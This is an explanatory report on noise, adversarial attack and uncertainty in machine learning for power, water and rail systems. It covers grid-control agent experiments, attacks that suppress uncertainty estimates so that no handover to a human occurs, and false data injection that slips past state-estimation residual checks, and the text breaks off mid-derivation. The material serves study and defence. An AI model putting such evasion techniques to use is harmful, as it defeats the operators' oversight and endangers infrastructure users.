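# Noise, attack and uncertainty in machine learning for critical infrastructure

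## The two perturbations and the two uncertainties

Critical infrastructure consists of the facilities and services that a society cannot do without for long, such as electricity grids, water supply, railways, roads and weather services. Operators now use machine learning (ML) for some of their work. ML programs derive their rules from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. They forecast the next day's electricity demand, suggest switching actions to grid control room staff, identify failing sensors in water plants, recognise obstacles on railway lines from camera images, and compute weather forecasts.

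An error in one of these tasks can cause a blackout or a collision, and the established ways of guarding against software errors are hard to apply to machine learning. In *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?*, Tambon, Laberge and colleagues (2021) reviewed 217 papers on the subject. They note that a specification used to cover only the code, but for an ML model it must also cover the training data and the learning process. Much of what can go wrong therefore lies in the data a model learned from and the data it receives in use.

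A stressor is anything that lowers an ML system's performance or the trust its output deserves. Of the four stressors in this report, two are perturbations and two are uncertainties. A natural perturbation is a change to the model's input that arises without regard to the model, such as sensor noise, a missing reading or fog in front of a camera. An adversarial perturbation is a change that someone designs to make the model err. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness that remains even when the model's inputs are known, and collecting more data does not reduce it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned, and more data or a better model could reduce it.

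A perturbation is an event that changes a model's input, while an uncertainty describes how far anyone can rely on a prediction and what limits that reliance. All four can therefore be present in the same hour. For example, a demand forecast on the hottest afternoon on record could face a natural perturbation, because a thermometer has stuck at yesterday's value, and an adversarial one, because somebody with access to the metering system has altered a few readings to push the forecast down. The model has no examples of such heat to go by, so its epistemic uncertainty is high. Aleatoric uncertainty remains as well, because even a perfect model could not foresee exactly when each household will switch on its air conditioning.

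Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, call the sources of uncertainty in such systems entangled. Sensor data is noisy and incomplete. For example, lens flare distorts a video image, and a manhole cover can return a radar echo where there is no obstacle. Engineers often use ML because the inputs are so messy, and the learned model adds its own uncertainty.

Sensor noise can be both a source of uncertainty and a perturbation. Creatis-Myriad's *Objectives and key references* (2026), a tutorial on uncertainty, lists measurement noise among the causes of aleatoric uncertainty. This is correct for noise already present in the training data, because a well-fitted model's error estimate will account for it. If the sensor gets noisier after training, the error estimate may well stay the same, and the extra noise then acts as a perturbation.

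### Average harm and worst-case harm

To test a model against natural perturbations, experimenters have to simulate them. *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) does this for tables of data in three ways. The first adds bell-curve noise to each feature (one number in the input), in proportion to how much that feature normally varies. The second deletes entries at random and fills the gaps with the median. The third shuffles some features across samples, so that each column keeps its overall distribution but loses its connection with the outcome. Such simulations cover only the perturbations that experimenters think of. Snow on a camera lens changes thousands of pixels by large amounts, but a human driver still sees the same scene. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) argues more generally that natural data vary in ways no limit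 on the size of a change can capture.

Tests against an attacker limit how much the input may change. This limit, the perturbation budget, usually caps either the change to any single feature or the overall size of the change across all features. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) suggests a natural scale for the budget. An image with 8 bits per pixel discards differences finer than 1/255 of the range, so a classifier should not change its answer because of them. For a pressure gauge in a water plant, the gauge's tolerance could set the scale. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered within the budget and that the model now gets wrong.

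The two kinds of test have different formulas. In them, f is the model, x is an input, y is the right answer, L is the loss (a number that grows with the error), δ is the disturbance and ε is the budget.

Natural risk = average over (x, y) of [ average over δ, drawn from nature, of L(f(x + δ), y) ]

Adversarial risk = average over (x, y) of [ maximum over all δ no larger than ε of L(f(x + δ), y) ]

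Natural risk and adversarial risk both average over the cases the model meets, but for each case natural risk averages over the possible disturbances, while adversarial risk takes the worst one. These names vary in the literature. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (Wang, Webb and Rainforth, 2019) uses "natural risk" for the loss on undisturbed inputs and calls the average over disturbances the "statistically robust risk".

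If every natural disturbance stays within the budget, the adversarial risk is at least as large as the average risk under natural noise, because a maximum is at least as large as an average over the same set. A low adversarial risk then implies a low risk under noise. This no longer holds when a disturbance exceeds the budget, and a dead sensor that reports zero is a far larger change than most budgets allow. Training against the worst case also degrades performance on ordinary inputs, according to several earlier findings listed in *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (2022). Wang and colleagues cite a 2018 result on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, in which a network reached 97% accuracy under attack on its training images but 47% on new ones.

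Wang and colleagues go further and argue that the worst case can be the wrong thing to measure. For example, a network that reads medical scans may face random noise from imperfect equipment. Suppose engineers make it withstand any attack on 80% of the scans, but ordinary noise often fools it on the other 20%, so many patients get a wrong diagnosis. A network that withstands 95% of random disturbances overall would serve the patients better, even if fewer scans were safe from attack. Adversarial risk does not capture this difference because it depends only on the worst disturbance of each scan.

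Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, treats the worst case as a matter for security and the probability of failure as a matter for safety, where engineers already use figures such as the probability that a nuclear plant's emergency shutdown fails when called on. Zhao adds that safety is a property of the whole system, including its redundancy and human oversight, so the model's probability of failure is only one input to the safety argument.

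This seems right, but the average has its own weakness. Varshney (2016), in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, observes that average loss describes long-run performance, whereas a deployed system meets a finite number of cases and may do much worse on those. The data behind the average may also come from the wrong distribution, and the right one may be impossible to identify. A utility can estimate the noise of its sensors from years of logs, but it has no such record for a storm that takes out half of them. An attacker has no distribution in this sense, since he will look for the point that random sampling almost never hits. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, robustness to one noise distribution carried over well to others, so an exact model of the noise was not necessary, but this finding gives no assurance against a deliberate attacker.

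### A score with 10,000 features

To see how far apart the two risks can be, suppose a model multiplies each of 10,000 features by a weight of +1 or −1, adds up the results and raises an alarm if the total falls below a threshold. For the current input, the total is 50 above the threshold, and this distance is called the margin.

If every feature now picks up independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, most of the effect cancels because some errors raise the total and others lower it. Variances of independent errors add, so the total has a variance of 10,000 × 0.1² = 100 and a standard deviation of 10. The margin is five standard deviations away, so normally distributed noise would cause a false alarm about once in 3.5 million readings.

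An attacker chooses the sign of each change. If the attacker moves each feature by only 0.005 in the direction that lowers the total, none of the changes cancel, and the total falls by 10,000 × 0.005 = 50, which is the whole margin. Each change is a twentieth of the noise's standard deviation, so nobody inspecting a single reading would notice anything odd.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued in 2014 that the effect of a coordinated change on the score grows in proportion to the number of features, even if the largest change to any one feature stays the same, whereas zero-mean noise does not shift the score on average. In one of their tests, a simple linear classifier misclassified 1.6% of handwritten 3s and 7s. Coordinated changes of a quarter of the brightness range raised the error rate to 99%, although people could still read the digits.

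Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that for a linear classifier with d features, random noise must, with high probability, be about √d times as long as the smallest successful worst-case change to alter the answer. For 10,000 features the factor is 100, so noise in the example above would need a standard deviation of 0.5 per feature (100 × 0.005) before a typical draw was as large as the margin. They extended the result to nonlinear classifiers whose decision boundary (the surface where the answer flips) does not curve too sharply, and reported that it accurately predicted the behaviour of deep image networks. Franceschi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise*, found the same scaling for further kinds of random noise.

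Few attackers of a grid or a water network could alter every reading. Fawzi and colleagues treat a related case, in which the attacker searches for the worst change within a randomly chosen subspace of m dimensions, and the factor becomes √(d/m). If m is 1% of d, the change needs to be only about ten times as long as the unrestricted worst case. The linear example gives the same ratio. An attacker who controls 100 of the 10,000 features must shift each of them by 0.5 to use up the margin, a change ten times as long as the one spread over all the features. It is also no longer invisible, because each altered reading is off by five standard deviations of the ordinary noise. A threat model, the statement of what an attacker wants, knows and can change, therefore has to specify how many sensors the attacker can reach.

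The noise in the example did so little harm because it was independent across features. Natural disturbances are often correlated. Suppose all the weights are +1 and all the sensors come from one batch whose calibration drifts down by 0.005. The total falls by 50, the same amount as under attack. A test that adds independent noise to each channel will miss this, which is a serious gap for infrastructure, where sensors share power supplies, clocks and weather.

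Researchers still dispute whether near-linear behaviour is the main cause of adversarial examples in deep networks. Some attribute them to reliance on features that predict well but break easily, and others to the geometry of high-dimensional spaces. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, favour the geometric explanation. They sampled the set of images that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence. On CIFAR-10, where each image consists of 3,072 numbers, this set had an effective dimension of about 3,060 for a standard network, compared with about 10 for natural photographs of the same class. A set that fills nearly the whole space lies close to every image, so a small change is enough to move an image into a wrong class. Across 18 networks, robustness rose as this dimension fell, but even in the most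 robust networks the dimension remained far above the human figure.

That evidence is a correlation among image classifiers, backed by a simplified geometric model, and is not a measurement of sensor networks. It does fit the arithmetic above in one respect, in that having many inputs lets small changes act in many directions. Salvatore and colleagues also state that, after more than a decade of research, no network comes close to human vision in withstanding such changes.

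### Randomness and missing knowledge

We need to know how much to trust a prediction, whether or not the input was perturbed. Creatis-Myriad lists several causes of aleatoric uncertainty besides sensor noise: the phenomenon itself may be random, the measurements may show only part of it, and the people labelling the training data may have faced ambiguous cases. *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (Ledda, 2023) describes this uncertainty in a classifier as overlap between the classes. For example, a plastic bag and a small animal on the track may produce the same image at dusk, and no amount of training will then enable the classifier to tell them apart from that image alone.

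Varshney defines epistemic uncertainty as the result of a lack of knowledge that people could obtain in principle, though gathering it may be impractical. *Navigating Uncertainties in Machine Learning for Structural Dynamics* (2024), a survey of ML for vibrating structures, lists typical causes: too little training data, a learning algorithm that settles on a local optimum, and an unsuitable modelling technique. Varshney ties safety to this kind of uncertainty in particular because harmful outcomes often occur in rare or unexpected conditions. Where the training data contain no examples, the model's output depends entirely on assumptions built into the learning method.

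Measurement engineers similarly distinguish type A uncertainty, which they evaluate statistically from repeated readings, from type B, which they evaluate by other means, such as a calibration certificate. *Modelling of measuring systems* (2024) finds that type A corresponds broadly, but not completely, to aleatoric uncertainty, and type B likewise to epistemic.

To put numbers on the two, forecasters commonly use an ensemble: several models, each trained a little differently, whose disagreement serves as a measure of what none of them has learned securely. Each model m predicts a mean and a variance for the outcome Y. The law of total variance then splits the uncertainty of the whole ensemble:

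Var(Y) = E[ Var(Y | m) ] + Var( E[Y | m] )

The first term is the average of the models' predicted variances and represents aleatoric uncertainty. The second is the variance of their predicted means and represents epistemic uncertainty.

Suppose five models predict that electricity demand at six tomorrow evening will be 980, 990, 1000, 1010 and 1020 megawatts (MW), each with a standard deviation of 30 MW. The aleatoric variance is 30² = 900. The predictions differ from their average of 1000 by 20, 10, 0, 10 and 20. The squares of these differences add up to 1,000, and dividing by five gives a variance of 200 from disagreement among the models. The total variance is 1,100, so the disagreement raises the standard deviation only from 30 to about 33 MW.

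A heat wave then arrives that is unlike anything in the training data. The five models extrapolate differently, and their means spread out to 900, 950, 1000, 1050 and 1100 MW, while each model's standard deviation stays at 30 MW. The aleatoric part stays at 900, but the epistemic part rises to (100² + 50² + 0 + 50² + 100²) / 5 = 5,000, so the total standard deviation is now about 77 MW. The central forecast has not changed. Operators who looked only at this forecast and each model's 30 MW standard deviation would expect an ordinary evening and might hold far too little generating capacity in reserve.

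| | Ordinary evening | Heat wave |
|---|---|---|
| Mean forecast | 1000 MW | 1000 MW |
| Aleatoric variance | 900 | 900 |
| Epistemic variance | 200 | 5,000 |
| Total standard deviation | about 33 MW | about 77 MW |

A classifier outputs probabilities for a set of classes, so variance is less convenient and entropy takes its place. The entropy of a probability distribution p is H(p) = −Σ p log p, summed over the classes. It is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when all classes are equally likely. The decomposition runs along the same lines:

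H(average of the models' p) = average of the models' H(p) + disagreement

The average entropy of the individual models' predictions represents aleatoric uncertainty. The disagreement term, which is the mutual information between the prediction and the choice of model, represents epistemic uncertainty.

Two models that detect obstacles on a railway line illustrate the difference. In one case, both give "obstacle" a probability of one half. The averaged prediction is then one half, with an entropy of one bit (with logarithms to base 2). Each model's own entropy is also one bit, so none of the uncertainty comes from disagreement; the image is ambiguous, and both predictions reflect that. In another case, one model gives "obstacle" a probability of one and the other gives it zero. The averaged prediction and its entropy are unchanged, but each model's own entropy is zero, so the whole bit is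 epistemic. A better camera could help in the first case and more training images of this kind of scene could help in the second, but an operator who received only the averaged probability could not tell the two cases apart.

The decomposition is mathematically exact, but researchers doubt that its two terms cleanly separate the two uncertainties in practice. One difficulty is that five models that share the same mistake agree perfectly, so the formula registers no disagreement. *Standardizing the Probabilistic Sources of Uncertainty* (Brando, Serra and colleagues, 2023) shows an ensemble whose members give similar forecasts across a region with hardly any data, because the trend on either side leads them all to the same curve. The paper therefore adds a third quantity, "domain uncertainty", which depends only on whether an input resembles the training inputs, not on the predictions.

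### When "irreducible" uncertainty shrinks

Aleatoric uncertainty, which textbooks often call irreducible, is irreducible only for a fixed set of inputs. Suppose a model forecasts evening demand using only the date and hour. Temperature moves demand with a standard deviation of 40 MW, and everything else, independently of temperature, moves it with a standard deviation of 30 MW. For this model, the variance is 40² + 30² = 2,500, a standard deviation of 50 MW, and all of it counts as aleatoric because more data on dates and hours would not reduce it.

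If the model is given a reliable temperature forecast and learns the relation, 1,600 of those 2,500 units disappear, even though nothing about the households has changed. *Navigating Uncertainties in Machine Learning for Structural Dynamics* accordingly describes the two labels as dependent on modelling choices and sometimes interchangeable. Brando and colleagues draw from the same fact the practical rule that if aleatoric uncertainty dominates, the inputs probably omit a variable that matters. A high aleatoric figure can therefore be a reason for an operator to look for another sensor rather than attribute the uncertainty to chance.

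### Shift, calibration, robustness and resilience

The heat wave is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it is used on. The shift may come from the world (a new climate, a new kind of electricity customer) or from the instruments. Tambon and colleagues define the term so broadly that it includes both deliberate attacks and random noise. That definition is too coarse for a safety argument, because attacks and noise require different tests, as the linear example shows. Shift tends to raise epistemic uncertainty, but an ensemble's uncertainty estimate may not reflect the increase, for the reason Brando and colleagues give.

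Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the observed frequency of being right. If a forecaster issues 90% intervals, about nine in ten of them should contain the actual demand. On an ordinary evening, an interval of 49 MW either side of the forecast, calculated from a standard deviation of 30 MW, contains close to that share of outcomes. If the true errors in the heat wave follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 77 MW, the same interval contains fewer than half. A model can thus be well calibrated over a whole year and badly miscalibrated in the week that matters most. A calibrated forecast may also be of little use to anyone scheduling power plants, for example if it always gives the long-run average with a suitably wide interval.

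Robustness is the ability to keep performing while inputs are perturbed, and resilience is the ability to adapt and recover after performance has dropped. A demand forecaster that hardly changes its output when one thermometer fails is robust to that failure. One that goes wrong for an hour, until staff or software detect the fault and switch to a neighbouring weather station, is resilient. Many authors use the words loosely. Tambon and colleagues, for example, describe robustness as the resilience of the model. The distinction matters in testing because tests on a fixed set of perturbed inputs can measure robustness but not resilience, as they include no recovery to observe.

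Many designs connect these ideas through a fallback to a simpler controller, a safe state or a human operator when the model is not trustworthy. A high uncertainty estimate triggers the fallback, so the estimate itself is worth attacking. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (2024) describes attacks that target the uncertainty measure instead of the prediction. In the heat-wave example, changing the inputs to bring all five means back to 1000 MW would cut the epistemic variance from 5,000 to zero without changing the forecast, and the system would not hand over to a human. By 2024, work on such attacks had dealt almost entirely with aleatoric estimates from single deterministic models. The same paper identified only one earlier study of epistemic uncertainty under attack, by the same research group.

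## A power-grid control assistant under faulty data and deliberate manipulation

Staff in a grid control room have to keep the current in every power line below the limit at which the line overheats. They can relieve a congested line, one that has reached this limit, by shifting output from one power station to another, curtailing wind or solar farms, or using storage. They can also change the topology, the way lines connect inside the substations. This redirects the flow without changing any generator's output, but even a network of 36 substations has about 2 × 10²¹ possible layouts, according to *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training* (Pan, Lee and colleagues, 2021).

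Researchers have therefore tried reinforcement learning, in which a program (the agent) learns by trial and error in a simulator which actions earn the most reward. Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos (2025), in *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents*, tested one such trained agent against natural and adversarial perturbations. They wanted a way to measure robustness and resilience because the EU's AI Act requires such qualities in high-risk systems but gives no detailed method for assessing them.

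They used Grid2Op, an open-source simulator that runs a grid in short steps, usually of five minutes. At each step the agent receives readings such as flows, loads and line connections and picks an action, and the simulator computes what happens to the grid. In a Grid2Op benchmark used in *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues, 2026), a line disconnects after more than three steps in a row above its limit, or at once if it carries more than twice the limit. Its flow then moves to other lines, which may disconnect in turn. The episode ends early if the simulator can no longer find a workable state.

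Tjhay and colleagues used the IEEE 14-bus network, a standard test case with 14 nodes, and ran 35 episodes of up to 8,064 steps. Each step represents five minutes, so a full episode covers 28 days.

### Falsifying the readings and leaving the grid alone

All the disturbances in the experiment altered the readings sent to the agent and left the simulated grid unchanged. Suppose a line with a limit of 100 MW carries 98 MW, and a 10% error lowers the reading to 88 MW. The agent leaves the line alone, demand rises a little, and the line overloads. If the error raises the reading to 108 MW instead, the agent may rearrange a substation unnecessarily and push power onto a line that was safe before.

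With this design, any loss of reward must come from the agent's decisions, because the grid and the demand are the same as in an undisturbed run. *Robustness of Reinforcement Learning-Based Congestion Management in Low-Voltage Grids* (Hoppe, Bouchkati and colleagues, 2026) uses the same design for the same reason, adding noise to the measurements but applying the agent's action to the true state of the grid. If an experimenter cuts a line instead, a blackout may follow even from perfect decisions, so the result is weaker evidence about the agent. The design is less realistic, however, because an ice storm can take out lines and sensors together, and an agent that copes with either loss alone may not cope with both.

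Tjhay and colleagues built three disturbers, as programs that sit between the grid and the agent:

- The random disturber imitates measurement faults and stands for natural perturbation.
- The gradient disturber works out how the agent's output responds to small changes in the readings, and shifts them in the direction most likely to alter the decision. Its perturbation budget is 10% of a reading.
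- The learned disturber is itself a reinforcement-learning agent, and practises against the grid agent until it finds manipulations that do harm. It also chooses when to act. Besides small changes, it may blank a reading or inflate it, which takes it outside the 10% cap.

### Measuring the damage and the recovery

Four quantities describe robustness. The lost reward is the difference in reward between the undisturbed and disturbed runs. The number of changed actions is how often the false readings change the agent's action. The time to grid failure is the number of steps before a blackout, and the reward per action relates the agent's reward to how much it intervenes.

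The measures complement each other because a changed action is not necessarily bad. Two different switching actions may relieve the same line equally well, so the count of changed actions rises while the reward stays the same. However, a single changed action on a strained grid can end the episode.

Tjhay and colleagues measure resilience by tracking the agent's reward over time. They record how long the reward takes to reach its low point, how long it then takes to recover, and the area between the disturbed and undisturbed reward curves. Suppose an agent normally earns 100 points a step. After a disturbance, its reward falls in a straight line to 60 over four steps, then climbs steadily back over the next eight. The area between the curves is a triangle of ½ × 12 × 40 = 240 points. Another agent's reward falls to 20 in two steps and recovers in four, which also gives ½ × 6 × 80 = 240 points.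 Both agents lose the same total reward, but an operator might much prefer the shallower dip because the deeper one could bring the grid close to a blackout.

Average recovery time covers only the dips in reward that the grid survived, because an episode that ends in a blackout has no recovery to measure. A fragile agent may therefore look quick to recover unless the average is read together with the time to failure. The reward can also return to normal for reasons unrelated to the agent, such as the disturber stopping or demand falling in the evening.

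### The gradient attack that did less than random faults

The agent withstood most of the random and gradient tests and collapsed under the learned disturber.

| | Random faults | Gradient disturber | Learned disturber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward and survival | above 90% in most tests | above 90% in most tests | below 30% |
| Changed actions per 1,000 steps | 6.1 to 33.7 | 1.7 | 53.4 |
| May exceed the 10% cap | no common cap | no | yes |

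Surprisingly, the deliberate attack changed fewer decisions than the accidental faults did, even though the worst disturbance within a given size limit does at least as much harm as the average one. Either the random faults were larger than the gradient disturber's changes, or the disturber failed to find the most harmful changes within its limit, and both explanations are plausible.

A dead sensor that reads zero is off by 100%, ten times the gradient disturber's 10% limit. The gradient method may also fall short for several other reasons. An agent of this type typically scores every available action and takes the highest, so shifting the scores has no effect until a different action scores highest. On a quiet grid the best action is usually to do nothing, probably by a wide margin. A gradient also describes only the response to very small changes around the current reading, so it is a poor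 guide to the effect of a 10% change where the scores are flat or jump suddenly. Finally, the gradient disturber does not wait until the grid is under strain.

The low figure for the gradient disturber is therefore weak evidence of safety, because it shows only that one search method found little. A better search within the same 10% might find more.

The learned disturber did far more damage than random faults while changing fewer decisions in total. With survival below 30%, a typical run lasted fewer than about 2,400 of the 8,064 steps. At 53.4 changed actions per 1,000 steps, that is fewer than about 130 changed actions before the grid failed. The harshest random test, at 33.7 per 1,000, would produce about 270 in a full episode. Timing and choice of target seem to matter more than the number of errors, so a test that only counts changed actions can underestimate the threat.

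The experiment cannot show how much of the learned disturber's advantage comes from skill and how much from its freedom to blank and inflate readings. The obvious next test would first limit all three disturbers to 10%, then allow all three to blank readings. If the learned disturber still outperformed the others by a wide margin, its timing would be the likely cause. If the gap closed, operators could do much to protect the agent by rejecting missing and implausible values before they reach it.

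There are other reasons not to apply the percentages to a real control room. A 14-node network has few alternative routes for power and few readings to falsify, and it is hard to guess which of these matters more on a national grid. Tjhay and colleagues tested only one agent, so there is no evidence of whether its weakness is typical. They also leave pass thresholds to future work, and without them nobody can say whether keeping 90% of the reward is good enough. The missing 10% might mean slightly more expensive electricity or a blackout in one of every ten episodes.

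In air traffic control, by contrast, human trainees already face a regulated assessment. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes two AI agents that took such an assessment. Both scored above the minimum in every area, but the assessors' overall grades were mostly unsatisfactory, and safety needed the most work. A single perceived safety error is often enough to lower a grade severely, whereas in an average reward many good steps can outweigh one terrible one.

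### Attackers that cut lines

Earlier research on grid agents mostly studied attacks on the grid itself. Pan and colleagues tested prize-winning agents from *Learning to Run a Power Network* (L2RPN), a series of competitions held on Grid2Op, against an adversary trained to disconnect power lines. The adversary earned reward whenever the grid agent lost reward. It could disconnect a line once every 50 steps and could target only about a sixth of the lines. Pan and colleagues also excluded any line whose loss caused an immediate blackout.

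Even random line cuts greatly reduced how long the agents survived. On a network of 36 substations, the winner of one of the 2020 competitions survived an average of 738 of 864 steps without an adversary, 55 with random cuts and 35 with the learned adversary. The winner of the other 2020 competition went from 864 steps to 104 and then 7. By contrast, the agent tested by Tjhay and colleagues withstood most random measurement faults. The comparison is loose because the grids and agents differ, but it makes sense that losing a line is worse than misreading one.

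Pan and colleagues trained an adversary against one competition agent and used it to attack another, whose survival fell from 451 steps to 98. The attacker did not need access to the second agent, so keeping an agent's code secret is not much of a defence. The agent that scored best in normal conditions was not the hardest to attack, so ranking agents by that score can put a more vulnerable one first.

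Pan and colleagues then tried adversarial training, which exposes the agent to attacks while it learns. They trained the agent for 100 rounds normally and for another 100 with an adversary cutting lines. The table gives the average number of steps survived, out of 864.

| Adversary during training | No attack | Random cuts | Cuts weighted by load | Learned adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 738 | 65 | 44 | 46 |
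| Random cuts | 746 | 102 | 141 | 24 |
| Cuts weighted by load | 776 | 91 | 108 | 39 |
| Learned adversary | 864 | 308 | 419 | 333 |

Training against the learned adversary helped in every test condition, including calm conditions, where the agent no longer had any blackouts in the ten test scenarios. The improvement also means that many of the earlier blackouts must have been avoidable, since no training could have helped if the cuts had made them inevitable. Training against random cuts helped far less, and it made the agent slightly worse against the learned adversary.

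Still, 333 steps is less than half an episode. The adversary also stayed fixed while the agent improved, and Pan and colleagues left training both at once to future work. A new adversary trained against the hardened agent might well find other lines to cut.

### Larger grids and a loophole

The most demanding recent test is the 2026 L2RPN challenge from AI4REALNET, an EU research project on AI for power grids, railways and air traffic. Each scenario lasted a week on a 118-bus network with 186 lines and 62 generators, and a simulated opponent cut lines from a list of 22. The entry by Krame Kadurha and colleagues completed 189 of the 208 final scenarios.

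Krame Kadurha and colleagues' controller lists promising actions using approximate power-flow formulas and optimisation, simulates the effect of each over the next ten minutes, and takes the best. The controller is not learned, but they tried learned parts in earlier versions. A program that proposed extra actions brought no measurable gain, one that ranked actions only equalled the hand-made ranking, and one that chose actions directly got worse with training. They do not claim that this holds for learned control in general.

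Part of the controller's success comes from a benchmark rule that cancels an attack in a region if any line on the opponent's list there is already out of service. The controller therefore keeps one such line disconnected in each of the three regions whenever the load allows. Over 764 local test runs, this cut attacks from 2,378 to 62. Krame Kadurha and colleagues acknowledge the reliance on this rule and note that a less restricted attacker could exploit the loss of redundancy from the disconnected lines.

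The trick helped only a little. The controller completed 706 of the 764 runs with it and 679 without it, so it can withstand many of these attacks even without the trick. But the opponent is mild. It favours heavily loaded lines, targeting the most loaded line four times as often as the least loaded, and it does not adapt to the controller. The result therefore provides little evidence of how the controller would perform against an adversary like the one Pan and colleagues trained.

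These attacks also did not falsify any readings. The controller starts every simulation from the observed state of the grid, so a false reading would distort both the list of actions and the check on them. Any safety check that relies on the agent's own data has the same problem. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026) proposes a "shield" that enforces safety while the system runs, regardless of what the agent has learned, and reports that the design also worked on a large transmission grid that was not used in training. Such a shield is a good safeguard against an agent's bad choices, but to protect against false readings it needs measurements that the same fault or attacker has not affected.

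### When the error lies in the model of the grid

Hoppe and colleagues studied false readings on a different kind of network, the low-voltage grid that serves homes. Their controller had to curtail solar output, car charging and heat pumps just enough to keep voltages and line loads within limits. It could observe and control only 10% of the connection points. They took the layout from a real German grid and the load profiles from future scenarios.

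The controller reduced the total size of the violations by 98.9% with exact measurements and by 98.8% with random noise based on the manufacturer's stated uncertainty. Hoppe and colleagues also trained a controller on a slightly wrong model of the grid, in which each line's electrical properties had random errors with a standard deviation of 5%. On the true grid, this controller reduced the total size of the violations by only 79.6%. A classifier that decides whether there is any violation to fix missed 9.2% of violations, compared with 0.3% when the grid model was correct.

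The wrong line data gave the controller incorrect information about the grid, so the resulting uncertainty is epistemic. They don't count as a perturbation, because the inputs in use were correct. A test that only added noise to the readings would have missed this larger problem, and the controller would have passed.

The test did not cover a drift shared across measurements, because the noise was independent from one measurement to the next. The errors in the grid model also happened to make voltages look higher than they were, so the controller curtailed too little. Another random draw might have made it curtail too much, which would have been worse for customers but caused fewer violations.

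### Railways, air traffic and the person at the desk

AI4REALNET has also begun deliberately disturbing agents in its other two fields, railways and air traffic. By September 2025, the project had defined 62 performance indicators and 12 test scenarios and had built disturbers for each field that simulate cyberattacks and failures, according to *AI for REAL-world NetWork operation*, a progress report on CORDIS, the European Commission's research portal. The railway tests run on the Flatland simulator and the air traffic tests on BlueSky. As in the grid experiment, the tests measure resilience by recovery after a disturbance. The indicators do not yet provide evidence, because AI4REALNET's *Evaluation and test protocols* schedules the results for two validation campaigns.

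Railway researchers have begun to test rescheduling in a public competition. In *Flatland-rl*, Egli (2026) invites entrants to reroute trains in dense traffic when unforeseen events disrupt the timetable. These events are random, so the competition covers natural disturbances but not deliberate ones. They also affect the railway itself, as line cuts affect a grid, rather than the data about it, so an entrant could do well without ever having faced a false report of a train's position.

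In all three fields, the project's designs keep people involved. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes assistants that make suggestions to an operator, and cites GridOptions as the first AI-based decision-support tool in the control room of a transmission company. GridOptions sets out evidence for and against several options, so the operator does more than accept or reject a single recommendation.

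Tjhay and colleagues tested an agent that acted alone. A human operator could have stopped some of its mistakes, but it is unclear how many. An operator who looks at the same falsified readings has little reason to doubt a suggestion that fits them, and the learned disturber strikes at moments of strain, when there is least time to check. The operator would need an independent sign that the agent is about to go wrong. *AINETUS*, Bessa's presentation of the project's open-source software, lists two such functions, one that predicts when an agent will fail and one that estimates uncertainty. Both would need to be tested in the same way as the agent, with the disturbers attacking the warning as well as the decision.

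## Telling a faulty sensor from a falsified one in power and water systems

The grid agents in the experiments above acted on whatever readings they received, whereas a real control room checks its readings first. It receives more measurements than it needs to work out the state of the grid (mainly the voltages at the grid's nodes), and because physical laws connect these measurements, they should agree with one another. A computer finds the state that best fits the readings, which is called state estimation, then compares each reading with the value that state implies. The difference between the two is the reading's residual.

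### Two meters on one line

Suppose two equally accurate meters measure the power on the same line and read 100 and 104 MW. The best estimate is their average, 102 MW, so each meter has a residual of 2 MW. If one meter then fails and reads 130 MW while the other reads 100 MW, the estimate is 115 MW and both residuals are 15 MW.

Whether a residual of 15 MW is too large depends on how noisy the meters are. The usual test squares each residual, divides it by the variance of that meter's error, and sums the results. If the errors have a standard deviation of 3 MW, the healthy pair, with residuals of 2 MW, scores (4 + 4)/9 = 0.9, and the faulty pair, with residuals of 15 MW, scores (225 + 225)/9 = 50. With normally distributed errors, a healthy pair scores above 6.6 only 1% of the time, so an operator who accepts a 1% false-alarm rate would set the threshold there. For a whole grid with m readings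 and n unknowns, the threshold comes from a chi-squared distribution with m − n degrees of freedom.

Now suppose an attacker raises both of the original readings by 30.

| | Meter A | Meter B | Estimate | Residuals | Score | Alarm above 6.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 100 | 104 | 102 | 2 | 0.9 | no |
| One faulty meter | 130 | 100 | 115 | 15 | 50 | yes |
| Both shifted by 30 | 130 | 134 | 132 | 2 | 0.9 | no |

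The faulty meter's error of 30 moves the estimate by 15 and each residual by 15, so a single fault cannot distort the estimate much without changing each residual by the same amount. The coordinated shift makes the estimate wrong by the full 30 and leaves the residuals unchanged.

Even when the alarm sounds, it does not identify the bad meter. *Data Injection Attacks on Smart Grids with Multiple Adversaries* (2016) distinguishes detecting bad data from identifying its source, and with two meters only detection is possible, because both have residuals of the same size. With a third meter reading 102, the estimate from 130, 100 and 102 is about 111, the faulty meter has the largest residual, and the computer can drop it and recalculate. But if an attacker raises two of the three readings, so that the meters show 130, 134 and 102, the estimate is 122 and the accurate meter has the largest residual.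 The computer then discards the only correct reading and estimates 132.

### Falsifications that fit the model

Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, proved that the two-meter problem is general. They used a linear approximation of the grid, known as the DC model:

z = Hx + e

Here z is the list of readings, x the unknown state, e the meter errors, and H a matrix that follows from the grid's layout and the electrical properties of its lines. Suppose an attacker adds Hc to the readings, where c is any error the attacker wants in the estimate. The estimate x̂ then becomes x̂ + c, and the new residual is

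(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

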